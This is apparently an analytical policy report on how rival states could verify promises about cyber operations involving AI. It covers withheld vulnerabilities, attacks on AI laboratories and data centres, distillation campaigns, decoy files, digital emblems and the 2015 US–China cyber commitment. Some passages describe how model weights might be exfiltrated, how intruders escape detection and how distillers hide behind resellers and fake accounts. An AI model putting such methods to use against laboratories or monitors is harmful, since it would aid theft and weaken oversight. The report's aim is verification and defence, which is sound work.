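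The arithmetic is also only valid if the flaws are independent, but one programming mistake often produces many similar flaws. If the 300 consisted of 30 families of ten, with every flaw in a family equally severe, the standard deviation would be about 20, and the same shortfall would be only one and a half standard deviations, which is not remarkable.

If a rival thinks a cheating state is twice as likely as an honest one to show such a gap, seeing the gap should raise its confidence in a breach from 50% to 67%. That might justify asking the state which software it had searched and how it rated severity, but not accusing it of withholding any particular vulnerability, because the test doesn't identify one.

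A state that expected the test could also pass it without disclosing anything more. It could withhold 200 of its minor flaws and publish only 100 flaws in total, including the same 15 severe ones, so that exactly 15% of its disclosures were severe. The public would be worse off because 200 more flaws would go unrepaired. The test also requires a severity rating for each disclosure, but the American government publishes only totals.

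### What a timestamped hash can prove

Hashes could show whether anyone had edited a developer's logs, and they can also show that somebody knew of a flaw by a certain date. The finder writes a description of the flaw and adds a long random number, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. The finder then deposits the file's hash, a short string of characters computed from it, with an outside body that records the date. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, the finder can publish the file, and a matching hash shows that the finder had that description by the recorded date. The same method could be used for records of human approval.

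A deposited hash establishes the latest date on which the finder could have learned of the flaw, but someone checking a promise needs the earliest. Suppose a state has promised to report flaws within 30 days. Its agency finds one in January, deposits a hash on 1 June and reports the flaw on 20 June. The record shows a delay of 19 days, which is within the limit, but the real delay was about five months. The agency could have its AI system automatically deposit a hash of every result, which would make the delay harder to hide, but it could also run a second copy of the system that did not.

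Hashes would be more useful after a leak. If a leaked file's hash matched one that the state had deposited three years earlier, the state could not dismiss the file as a recent forgery. But a state that intended to cheat would avoid depositing hashes of the flaws it meant to keep.

No set of records can prove that a state is withholding no vulnerabilities, because a ministry does not have to write them down. An employee can memorize a vulnerability and leave the building, whereas a missile needs a silo or launcher that a satellite might photograph.

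AI may also make stockpiles less necessary. The developers in the RAND study needed a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, while SecurityWeek describes a machine that does it in 20 hours from a written description. A state with a model that could find and exploit flaws this quickly might not bother to search until it had a target. It would have no stockpile to declare, and a promise to disclose what its AI had found would require nothing until it ran the search.

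### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

In December 2026 the public learned of a restricted discovery because the companies that made it announced it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

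The companies wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. But outsiders cannot check these claims without the details that the companies have withheld.

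This is only a partial case of withholding. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single software maker could repair them. The remedy is for everyone to switch to the newer methods, which the companies publicly urged people to do, but they did not name the vulnerable methods. Naming them would help organisations decide which systems to replace first, but it would also tell attackers where to look.

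Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) detailed improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company appears to publish such findings when they are harmless and restrict the rest. That policy is defensible, but it means outsiders should expect to hear less about the most important findings than about harmless ones.

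A rival government would have learned that the US government knows of weaknesses in cryptography that other countries may be using. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, so the US government knew by then, but without discovery dates nobody outside can tell whether it had waited days or months. The rival also cannot tell whether American spies have used the weaknesses. The companies could have deposited hashes of their findings, but they did not mention doing so.

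It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, one rediscovered the other's findings within months. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, so a foreign laboratory may have made the same discovery and told only its own government.

Even if everyone involved had kept quiet, one sign might still have been visible. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. But an outsider who noticed the hurry could easily have attributed it to progress in quantum computing.

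## Could anyone tell that a state had left AI infrastructure alone?

An attack on AI infrastructure, unlike a withheld flaw, always has a victim who might notice it. If a state shuts down a data centre, customers lose service within minutes, but a laboratory whose model weights are copied still has the originals and may never find out. A year without known incidents is therefore good evidence that a state has not shut anything down, but poor evidence that it has not stolen anything.

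### How visible each act is

A promise could cover at least four acts. The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| Act | What someone might notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting a data centre | Customers lose service | Within minutes, though finding the cause takes longer |
| Spying on staff | A suspicious message or login | Days to months, if anyone recognises it |
| Planting access for later use | Malware or an unexplained account | Often months or years |
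| Stealing model weights | An unusually large transfer of data | At once if the laboratory monitors transfers, otherwise perhaps never |

An outage is obvious, but a cyberattack that stops servers can look like a failed update or a cooling fault. Engineers have to rule out these causes before anyone can reasonably accuse a state.

Planted access can stay hidden for much longer. In 2024 American agencies said that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Even when someone finds such access, its purpose may be unclear. Interface treats some spying on infrastructure companies as tolerable, but calls planting malware there for future disruption a dangerous escalation. The same hidden account could be used for spying or sabotage, so if a promise forbade only preparations for sabotage, there would be a lot of room to dispute whether the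 account violated it.

Thieves who want a model's weights have to move a lot of data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it at 50 gigabytes a day would take 40 days, and that flow might not stand out at a company that moves far more data every day. Laboratories can make this harder by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic said in 2025 it had begun to do. An employee with the right access could still carry the file out on a portable drive.

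### What states have done or stand accused of

Public accusations in 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned drone strikes, phishing and mass querying rather than stolen model weights. Drone strikes would not break a promise about cyber operations, but they show how quickly the facts can emerge when a state disrupts a data centre.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. Two of the three groups of data centres in the company's Emirates region went offline. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit a site in the Emirates, causing "sparks and fire", and confirmed the next day that they were drones, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that AWS disclosed the damage on its public status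 page and that Iran confirmed it had targeted the company. The outage, the physical damage and Iran's admission are about as much evidence as a verifier could hope for.

It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. AWS said a drone landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the hit to debris from a nearby strike, and Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* leaves the question open. Intent would matter under a promise not to *target* data centres, because an accidental hit would not break it.

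Attacks on Iran's own data centres are harder to attribute. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says that "US or Israeli forces" reportedly hit one in Tehran in March. Anyone checking separate promises by the two governments would need to know which one carried out the strike.

The evidence about espionage is thinner. On 1 October the security company Proofpoint described phishing by a group that it calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and then as a former State Department economist. The first messages were harmless invitations, such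 as one to join an invented advisory committee on AI. People who replied received links to a fake login page (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*).

Proofpoint linked the group to China based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. The targets are the weakest evidence, because many companies and governments would like to know what the US government plans for AI export controls. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

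The campaign might not break a promise to leave AI infrastructure alone, even if Beijing ordered it. The recipients advised on AI policy at think tanks, universities and law firms, and Proofpoint thought the group wanted to learn how the United States makes policy rather than to steal technology. A promise that covered the staff of AI laboratories would not protect these people, and few governments would accept one that covered everybody who works on AI, because it would forbid a good deal of ordinary political espionage.

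Proofpoint had reported a more relevant case in 2024. That May, a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to people connected with one leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Proofpoint identified fewer than ten targets, the same figure Stan gives for the 2026 campaign. With so few recipients, a campaign may stay secret if two or three people delete the message without reporting it.

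Insiders can also take secrets without hacking anything. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors could name the engineer, but a theft that benefits companies doesn't necessarily mean that a government ordered it.

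### Does mass querying count as an attack?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions and hide who was making the requests. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation that month against seven laboratories, which it said had also used fake accounts.

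Whether this counts as targeting AI infrastructure depends on whether a promise forbids a method or a result. The requests reached the models through accounts and resellers, so nobody had to break into a server. The weights stayed where they were and other customers kept their service. A promise not to hack, damage or impair AI systems would cover this only where someone used a stolen account.

The result looks more like theft. According to the agencies, the companies deliberately extracted abilities that American developers had spent heavily to create, and saved themselves time and money. But a promise not to extract a rival's abilities would need a way to distinguish extraction from heavy use. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, and object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of the developers' terms of use. Breaching those terms is a matter of contract, and it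 would be odd if a company could change what a treaty forbids by rewriting them.

The state's role is a separate difficulty. The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered or helped them. The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure applies to activity that a state conducts or knowingly supports. Another of the eleven norms asks states not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, but it is doubtful whether distillation is one. Even if everything in the advisory is true, China might not have broken any promise of this kind.

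Outsiders also cannot check much of the advisory. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list American models and the skills taken from them, but not the accounts or documents that led the agencies to this conclusion. At least one detail is wrong. The advisory dates DeepSeek's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. This may be an error in the dates, and it does not make the main accusation false.

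Other accounts support this. Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and Google has described similar attempts on Gemini, according to Just Security. When the White House made the accusation in an April 2026 memo, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

In one respect, distillation is the easiest of these activities to detect, because every request goes to the developer. But negotiators would do better to cover it in a separate agreement. If they left it unclear whether this one covered distillation, Washington could accuse Beijing of a breach on the first day, and Beijing could answer that its companies were only customers.

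### How much a quiet year is worth

Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a state ran three operations against AI laboratories in a year, and a 50% chance that it ran none. Each operation has a 20% chance that somebody will detect it and trace it to the state. If the operations are independent, the chance that all three escape is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A state that ran none is certain to have a quiet year, as long as nobody blames it wrongly. After a year without findings, the probability that it ran the three operations is therefore

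0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 1) ≈ 34%.

The rival has learned something but would still be foolish to rely on the promise. If each operation instead had a 70% chance of being detected and attributed, all three would go undetected or unattributed only 2.7% of the time, and the quiet year would lower the probability that the state had broken its promise to about 3%.

These invented figures overstate how much a verifier could infer from a quiet year. If the state used the same undiscovered method for all three operations and one escaped detection, the others would be more likely to escape too. In the extreme case, a quiet year would be no stronger evidence than if there had been a single operation, and the probability would fall only to 44% at the lower detection rate and 23% at the higher one. A state that wants a model's weights may need only one successful theft anyway.

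A year may also be too short for outsiders to expose an operation. Proofpoint published its findings almost eight months after the email from the sender posing as an Anthropic employee. If outsiders eventually exposed 20% of operations but only half of those within the year, the first answer would be 42% instead of 34%.

The 20% could be the product of three rates. For example, if a victim notices half of all operations and reports 60% of those, and investigators trace two thirds of the reported ones to the state, the result is 20%.

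Laboratories may well not notice a skilled intruder. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale. A company at level 3 can keep out criminals but cannot reliably stop a government's hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, the company had put state attackers with new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no leading developer met the standard of protecting against them. The scale measures protection rather than detection, but an intruder skilled enough to get past the defences can often avoid detection too.

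Victims who notice an intrusion may keep quiet. According to The New York Times, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details about its technology. Executives told employees in April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no foreign government behind him. The public learned of the breach in July 2024. The executives may have been right, but no outside investigator could test their belief while the evidence was fresh.

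Tracing an operation to a state is often the hardest part. According to UNIDIR, states at the UN plenary in July complained that governments use proxies so they can plausibly deny involvement. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes China-linked phishing by a group that probably only breaks into email accounts. The researchers thought this narrow focus might point to a specific government contract. Investigators who caught such a contractor might never see the contract. Criminals also steal from AI companies for money, and a state could buy what they stole without having ordered the theft.

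Shared computers also make it hard to tell what an intruder was targeting. The AWS facilities that Iran damaged supported banking, ride sharing and food delivery, and the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. An intruder looking for a bank's records might enter a server that also belongs to an AI laboratory's supplier, and a victim could mistake this for an attack on the laboratory. The opposite mistake would hide a breach if the cloud company recorded a break-in at one of its customers and nobody realised that the intruder was after a model.

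### Raising the chance of detection

The table continues the example by showing what might happen if laboratories used decoys, the law required them to report intrusions, and victims shared their logs.

| Measures in place | Victim notices | Victim reports | Investigators identify the state | All three | Probability of three operations after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 67% | 20% | 34% |
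| Mandatory reporting | 50% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 23% |
| Decoys | 90% | 60% | 67% | 36% | 21% |
| Reporting and decoys | 90% | 100% | 67% | 60% | 6% |
| Reporting, decoys and shared logs | 90% | 100% | 78% | 70% | 3% |

The figures for each measure are guesses, and 90% is optimistic for decoys. But because the three chances are multiplied together, improving only one still leaves the rival with considerable doubt.

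A decoy file is a fake that nobody has a good reason to open. A laboratory could store a file labelled as the weights of an unreleased model beside the real ones, and set off an alarm whenever anyone reads it. It could also leave a false password in an internal document and watch for attempts to use it. Decoys are cheap and catch intruders who use new methods. They work less well against an insider who knows which files are real, or an AI agent told to look for traps. Backup software that opens every file would also set off the alarm unless staff excluded it.

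A more elaborate decoy would be a working but inferior model, trained to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. If a foreign company's product later gave the same answer, the laboratory would have strong evidence of theft. The laboratory could not run this test if an intelligence service studied the stolen model in private. The agencies' advisory recommends a similar measure against distillation, which is to subtly change the answers that suspicious accounts receive, but the aim there is to make the answers less useful.

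Mandatory reporting helps only if the law covers thefts that cause no obvious harm. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, gives AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but it counts the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report a spy who copied a model and harmed nobody. Canada's new reporting law covers only designated operators in certain sectors, which would leave out a laboratory that rented its computers. Legislators could fix both gaps by requiring a report of any unauthorised access to weights. Companies would object that early reports are often wrong and that leaks could embarrass them, so the reports might have to go to an agency in confidence, and a rival government would then have to trust that agency's summary.

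Shared logs mainly help investigators work out who was responsible. Citizen Lab's researchers could tie attacks on different victims to one group because it kept reusing the same web domains and false identities. A laboratory that saw only its own phishing messages would have missed the connection. The American agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records so that they can detect a campaign spread across several of them. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations within a day once they compared evidence. But a shared collection of security logs would itself be a valuable target.

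### What a digital emblem could show

A state accused of attacking a protected system might say it did not know what the system was. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem that would make this excuse harder to use. It unveiled a prototype for humanitarian and health organisations in July 2026 (Burkhalter, *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, 2026). The project has some support in China, where the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen chose it as an outstanding case in November, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). Seydtaghia, a journalist at Le Temps, doubts whether armed forces and other hackers will respect the emblem.

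A digital emblem works like a red cross painted on a hospital roof. A protected organisation attaches it to the domain name of a service, such as a hospital's patient database. Before an operation, an attacker looks up the name, finds the emblem, and checks that it is genuine and that a competent authority has approved its use. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out what such a system must do.

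One of their requirements is that the target cannot detect the check, because armed forces would not look for emblems if doing so warned their targets of an attack. But an undetectable check also prevents the victim from proving that the attacker looked. The draft describes three things someone might later want to prove: that the emblem was available at the time of the attack, that the attacker retrieved it, and that the attacker confirmed it was genuine. Only the attacker could prove the last, and Fainchtein and colleagues say that proving either retrieval or confirmation is incompatible with undetectable checking. A victim could therefore prove at most that the emblem was available, and so that the attacker could have known about it.

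This might be enough if states promised to look for an emblem before every operation and to leave marked systems alone. A state that attacked a marked system would then have broken its promise, either by ignoring the emblem or by failing to look. The victim would still need proof that the emblem was in place at the time. That could be difficult, because the draft also requires that organisations be able to remove an emblem without leaving a trace, in case it attracts attackers. An outside body could keep dated copies, but proof of presence is so far only a possible extension to the design.

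Investigators can sometimes prove that attackers knew what their target was, even if it carried no emblem. After hackers stole data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people from the ICRC's servers, the organisation said in 2022 that the attackers had written code to run only on those servers. The code contained the servers' hardware address, which made an accident very unlikely. If investigators ever obtained an AI agent's logs, these could be even clearer evidence, since they might contain the operator's description of the target.

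AI laboratories could not use the emblem as it stands. It signals protection that already exists under the laws of war, and Fainchtein and colleagues limit it to services with solely protected purposes, such as medical care. A hospital's own diagnostic model might qualify, but a commercial data centre that serves banks, food delivery companies and an army would not. States would first have to agree that AI infrastructure deserves protection and then create an emblem for it. They would also have to mark systems that have no domain name, which may include many of the computers laboratories use to train their models.

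Such a sign would add little at the best-known laboratories, because a state that broke into OpenAI's own network could hardly claim to have mistaken its target. It would be more useful on rented cloud servers, where an intruder might really not know whose model was running.

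## What happened when the 2015 US–China cyber commitment was checked?

In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack for trade secrets to benefit their own companies. A security company recorded a steep fall in Chinese intrusions, but it had begun more than a year before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, though they had better evidence of who had been hacked than of why.

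### The promise

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the commitment during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", such as trade secrets and other confidential business data, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

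To prove a breach, an accuser would have to show that a government carried out or knowingly supported the hacking, that the hackers stole business information, and that they meant to help companies compete. The commitment still allowed spying for military or political purposes. Its wording did not limit the promise to victims in the two countries, so stealing a German company's designs for a Chinese competitor would also have broken it.

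The governments set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue, which was to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for information about malicious activity. The agreement included no inspections and no procedure for deciding whether a theft had taken place.

Obama said that the United States would be "watching carefully", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. American intelligence agencies and security companies did the monitoring. The agencies kept most of their evidence secret, while the companies published some of theirs. The law firm Akin Gump foresaw in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* that Washington, to protect its intelligence sources, might withhold its proof of who was behind a theft.

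The commitment also applied to the United States. At the announcement, Obama said his government did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain. The public debate that followed was almost entirely about China.

### FireEye's count

The most detailed public check was *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security company known for investigating Chinese hackers. FireEye counted 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It counted only successful entries into a victim's network. The data came from its investigations of break-ins, the networks it monitored for customers, and its security products.

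FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* and the Council on Foreign Relations reported these monthly figures from FireEye's data.

| Month | Active intrusions |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| Shortly after the September 2015 promise | About 10 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

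FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014. It saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity during the meeting.

The figures are for all intrusions active in a given month, not only new ones. Those for February 2013 and April 2014 alone add up to half of the 262, so FireEye probably counted a long intrusion in every month it lasted. The numbers would therefore also fall if victims began removing intruders sooner, even if hackers broke in as often as before.

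The blog emptywheel (2016) also pointed out that victims often discover intrusions months or years late, so the most recent figures might still rise. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese groups had 70 intrusions under way every month, and that victims discovered half of them within six months, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. By June 2016 FireEye would have known about 95% of the intrusions from April 2014, 65% of those from September 2015 and 11% of those from May 2016. Its monthly figures would have fallen from about 67 to 45 and then to eight, even though the actual number of intrusions had stayed the same.

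Late discovery could therefore explain much of the drop in 2016, but not why FireEye saw only about ten intrusions a month in late 2015 instead of 45. The example also exaggerates the effect of late discovery, because it treats every intrusion as new when some were older and victims had more time to discover them.

FireEye had 3,100 customers in 67 countries, according to Weedon's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2015), but they were not a random sample of companies. Of the 262 intrusions, 182 were in the United States, and FireEye recorded fewer in Taiwan than in Switzerland, which surely reflects where it did business more than what interested Chinese spies. If hackers had moved from large American corporations to small suppliers without a security contract, FireEye would have recorded a decline. It did not publish separate curves by country or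 industry, so outsiders could not check for this. One critic in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* objected to drawing trends from "a small sample size".

Some press reports made the decline look larger than it was. FCW compared the 60 to 70 Chinese groups that researchers had tracked in 2013 with 13 groups active from September 2015 to June 2016. But the 13 included only groups that had repeatedly broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Others were active in Russia and the Asia-Pacific region during the same months.

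Still, FireEye sold protection against hackers and had little commercial reason to invent a decline. John Carlin, the Justice Department's head of national security, confirmed its findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that intelligence officials "quietly echoed" them. These officials could draw on secret evidence, but they were not fully independent of FireEye, because a senior official told Reuters that the company's report would feed into the government's monitoring. The official also said that Washington was not yet ready to say China was fully complying (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*).

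### Fewer thefts, or fewer that anyone noticed?

China may have stolen less because it was keeping its promise, because it was reorganising its army, or because it feared sanctions. Or it may have stolen as much as before, using stealthier methods or different agencies. Someone checking the promise mainly needs to find out whether the thefts stopped, before asking why.

Stealthier methods alone probably don't explain the drop. FireEye's figures fell to about a seventh of their earlier level between April 2014 and late 2015, or to about a fifth after correcting for late discovery as in the example. If the real number of intrusions had stayed the same, hackers would have had to become five times harder to detect in about eighteen months. If they had become only twice as hard to detect, the real number would still have fallen by more than half.

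FireEye saw no coordinated change in how the groups worked. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, and some of the new ones could evade detection, but it kept using some of the old ones. Another group changed nothing between mid-2014 and June 2016 while it broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. FireEye could study only the groups it still detected, so any group that had learned to hide completely would be missing from this evidence.

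A shift of work between agencies could produce a sharper drop in recorded intrusions. In February 2016, the security company CrowdStrike described a "mission shift" from the army to the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Analysts recognise hacking groups partly by their tools and habits, so they might not have recognised new teams as Chinese at first. FireEye would then have recorded fewer Chinese intrusions even if the new teams had been as active as the old ones.

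U.S. indictments fit this explanation. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage, and in 2018 it charged two hackers it linked to the Ministry of State Security. But prosecutors can charge only people they can identify, so the defendants are a poor guide to who did most of the hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With the Ministry of State Security Charged* says the two hackers had been active for more than a decade, so at least some of the ministry's hackers were at work long before the army's share declined.

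That group, known as APT10, allegedly broke into managed service providers, which store and process data for other companies. One such break-in can give hackers access to many clients, so the number of intrusions can fall while the amount of stolen information rises.

Most likely, Chinese groups did break into fewer of the companies that FireEye could see, and the change in agencies and methods made the decline look larger than it was. *Careful What You Wish for* (2018), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly described the threat as "transformed, not diminished", because intrusions had fallen while Chinese cyber forces had become more professional.

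The promise came too late to have started the decline, as did the main reorganisation of the army's cyber forces, which Xi announced on 31 December 2015. But his campaign against corruption had begun by early 2013, and FireEye expected such reforms to curb unauthorised use of state resources, which could include soldiers hacking for private clients.

The indictment of the five officers in May 2014 best fits the timing of the decline. Publicity alone had less effect. FireEye's figures were higher in April 2014 than in February 2013, when Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later bought, exposed one of the army's hacking units. The threat of sanctions became serious only in 2015, when in April Obama signed an order allowing them and in late summer newspapers reported that he was preparing to use it. That threat could explain the drop just before Xi's visit, but not the start of the decline.

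Kevin Mandia of FireEye thought that the various pressures had "all contributed to a positive result". That is plausible, but so much changed within two years that nobody can tell how much each pressure contributed. Separate curves for the 182 intrusions in the United States and the 80 elsewhere would have helped, since pressure from Washington should have protected American companies more than others. One group did stop breaking into American organisations and then hacked victims in Taiwan, India and Japan, but the other 71 groups may not have done the same.

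### What were the remaining intrusions for?

China had promised to stop, so even a 90% fall in intrusions would not have shown that it was keeping its promise. The remaining intrusions could all have been breaches. Within weeks of the announcement, CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies. CrowdStrike blocked the attempts, so nobody could see what the hackers would have taken.

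FireEye described ten further cases or sets of cases from the period after the commitment, but it did not report seeing business files leave a network in any of them. Three groups got into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them. Another intruder collected files on navigational software at an American technology company, probably to copy them out of the network. Hackers also prepared to take a European consultancy's files about technology used in American military projects.

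The navigational software shows how hard the promise was to check. The theft was permitted if the files went to engineers designing a missile, but it was a breach if they went to a company building navigation systems for cars. They could have gone to both, and the victim's network would have looked the same in every case. FireEye wrote that it was difficult to classify such espionage "without visibility into the data's end use". The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* raises the same problem with South Korean and Japanese conglomerates, which sell to armies as well as consumers.

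It was also unclear how much of the hacking China's government was responsible for. The 72 groups FireEye examined included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company doubted that the state directed or supported them all to the same degree. If a criminal stole a design and sold it to a Chinese manufacturer, China would have broken the commitment only if officials knowingly supported the theft.

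This left room for very different assessments. A State Department report of June 2016 found that security companies disagreed about whether China was cutting back, and it described China's hackers as the most persistent and damaging of any state's in 2015 (Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks 'Ongoing'*). But its main examples were thefts of personal data from two health insurers and the US government's personnel office, which had all become public before the promise and were not mainly about trade secrets. In April 2018, CNAS (2018) found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement, and said the agreement's ambiguous terms made breaches hard to demonstrate.

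### The accusations of 2018

By then the US Trade Representative had accused China of breaking the agreement, in a report that the government used to justify tariffs. In July, the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" the commitment and might seek further talks (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The trade office had an interest in making a strong accusation, and the diplomats wanted to keep talks open, so neither statement helps an outsider much without the evidence behind it.

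The Justice Department gave more detail in December, when it charged the two alleged members of APT10. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the alleged hacking violated the 2015 commitment. The alleged hacking continued into 2018 and had victims in at least a dozen countries.

To establish a commercial motive, Rosenstein pointed out that many of the targeted companies worked in industries that China had marked for development in its "Made in China 2025" plan. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a military spy would be interested in many of the same industries. Suppose 80% of a commercial thief's targets were in those industries, compared with 60% of a military spy's. One such target would then raise the probability of a commercial motive from 50% to only 57%.

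The victims with little obvious military value are better evidence. Rosenstein listed packaging and medical equipment companies, whose secrets would be more useful to a competitor than to an army. But the hackers might have collected those companies' data because they shared a service provider with the real target. To rule this out, investigators would need the hackers' orders or proof that a Chinese company had received the files. Rosenstein mentioned neither, and no court had yet tested the charges.

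The accusations don't show that China had been cheating since 2015. It might have kept its promise for a year or two and then broken it. Segal may imply this in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, which describes a downturn after the agreement, followed by evidence that Beijing had adapted its methods. Or the thefts the promise covered might never have stopped.

### Checking an AI restraint the same way

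A promise to supervise AI agents would be similarly hard to check, because the victim of an AI-run intrusion usually cannot tell whether a person approved it. Even if outsiders found that AI-run intrusions had fallen by 90%, they would not know whether people were supervising the rest.

The purpose of a theft is in one way easier to establish than a missing approval, because stolen designs may turn up years later in a competitor's product. A missing approval leaves no such evidence. But an AI developer's records can show what an operator approved, as Anthropic's did in the GTG-1002 campaign. FireEye had no comparable records from the ministry or company that received a stolen file.

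FireEye's figures were useful because they began in 2013. If the company had started counting in the summer of 2015, it would have seen a steep drop around the time of the promise and might have credited the promise for it. Anyone measuring the effect of a promise about AI-run intrusions should therefore start counting the intrusions before governments make the promise, and keep the method and the set of victims as constant as possible.

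Even a good count of intrusions may be harder to interpret now than FireEye's was. FireEye's analysts could assign intrusions to Chinese groups partly because many groups had distinctive tools. Hackers in many countries can now run the same published frameworks, such as ARTEX, and the same open-weight models. If China carried out fewer AI-run intrusions while criminals carried out more, an observer who could not tell them apart might see no decline.

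One promise between two governments also cannot show how often such promises work. Nobody knows how much Chinese hacking would have fallen without the agreement, and there is no similar pair of rivals without one to compare. The case is also a poor guide to promises about withheld flaws, because FireEye could at least count break-ins, but outsiders cannot count flaws that a state finds and never uses.

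## What monitoring might rival states accept?

Rival states are most likely to accept monitoring that shows whether each has kept its promise and reveals little else. Inspectors can count missiles without making them less effective, but a secret software flaw is much less useful once a rival has seen it. A record of who approved a break-in also identifies the victim. Researchers have proposed several kinds of monitoring that might limit this exposure, but most rely on states to declare or record their own secret operations.

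### What made some arms agreements checkable

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each. The two governments told each other where these weapons were, gave each one an identifying number and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the hosts could cover the warheads to hide what they looked like.

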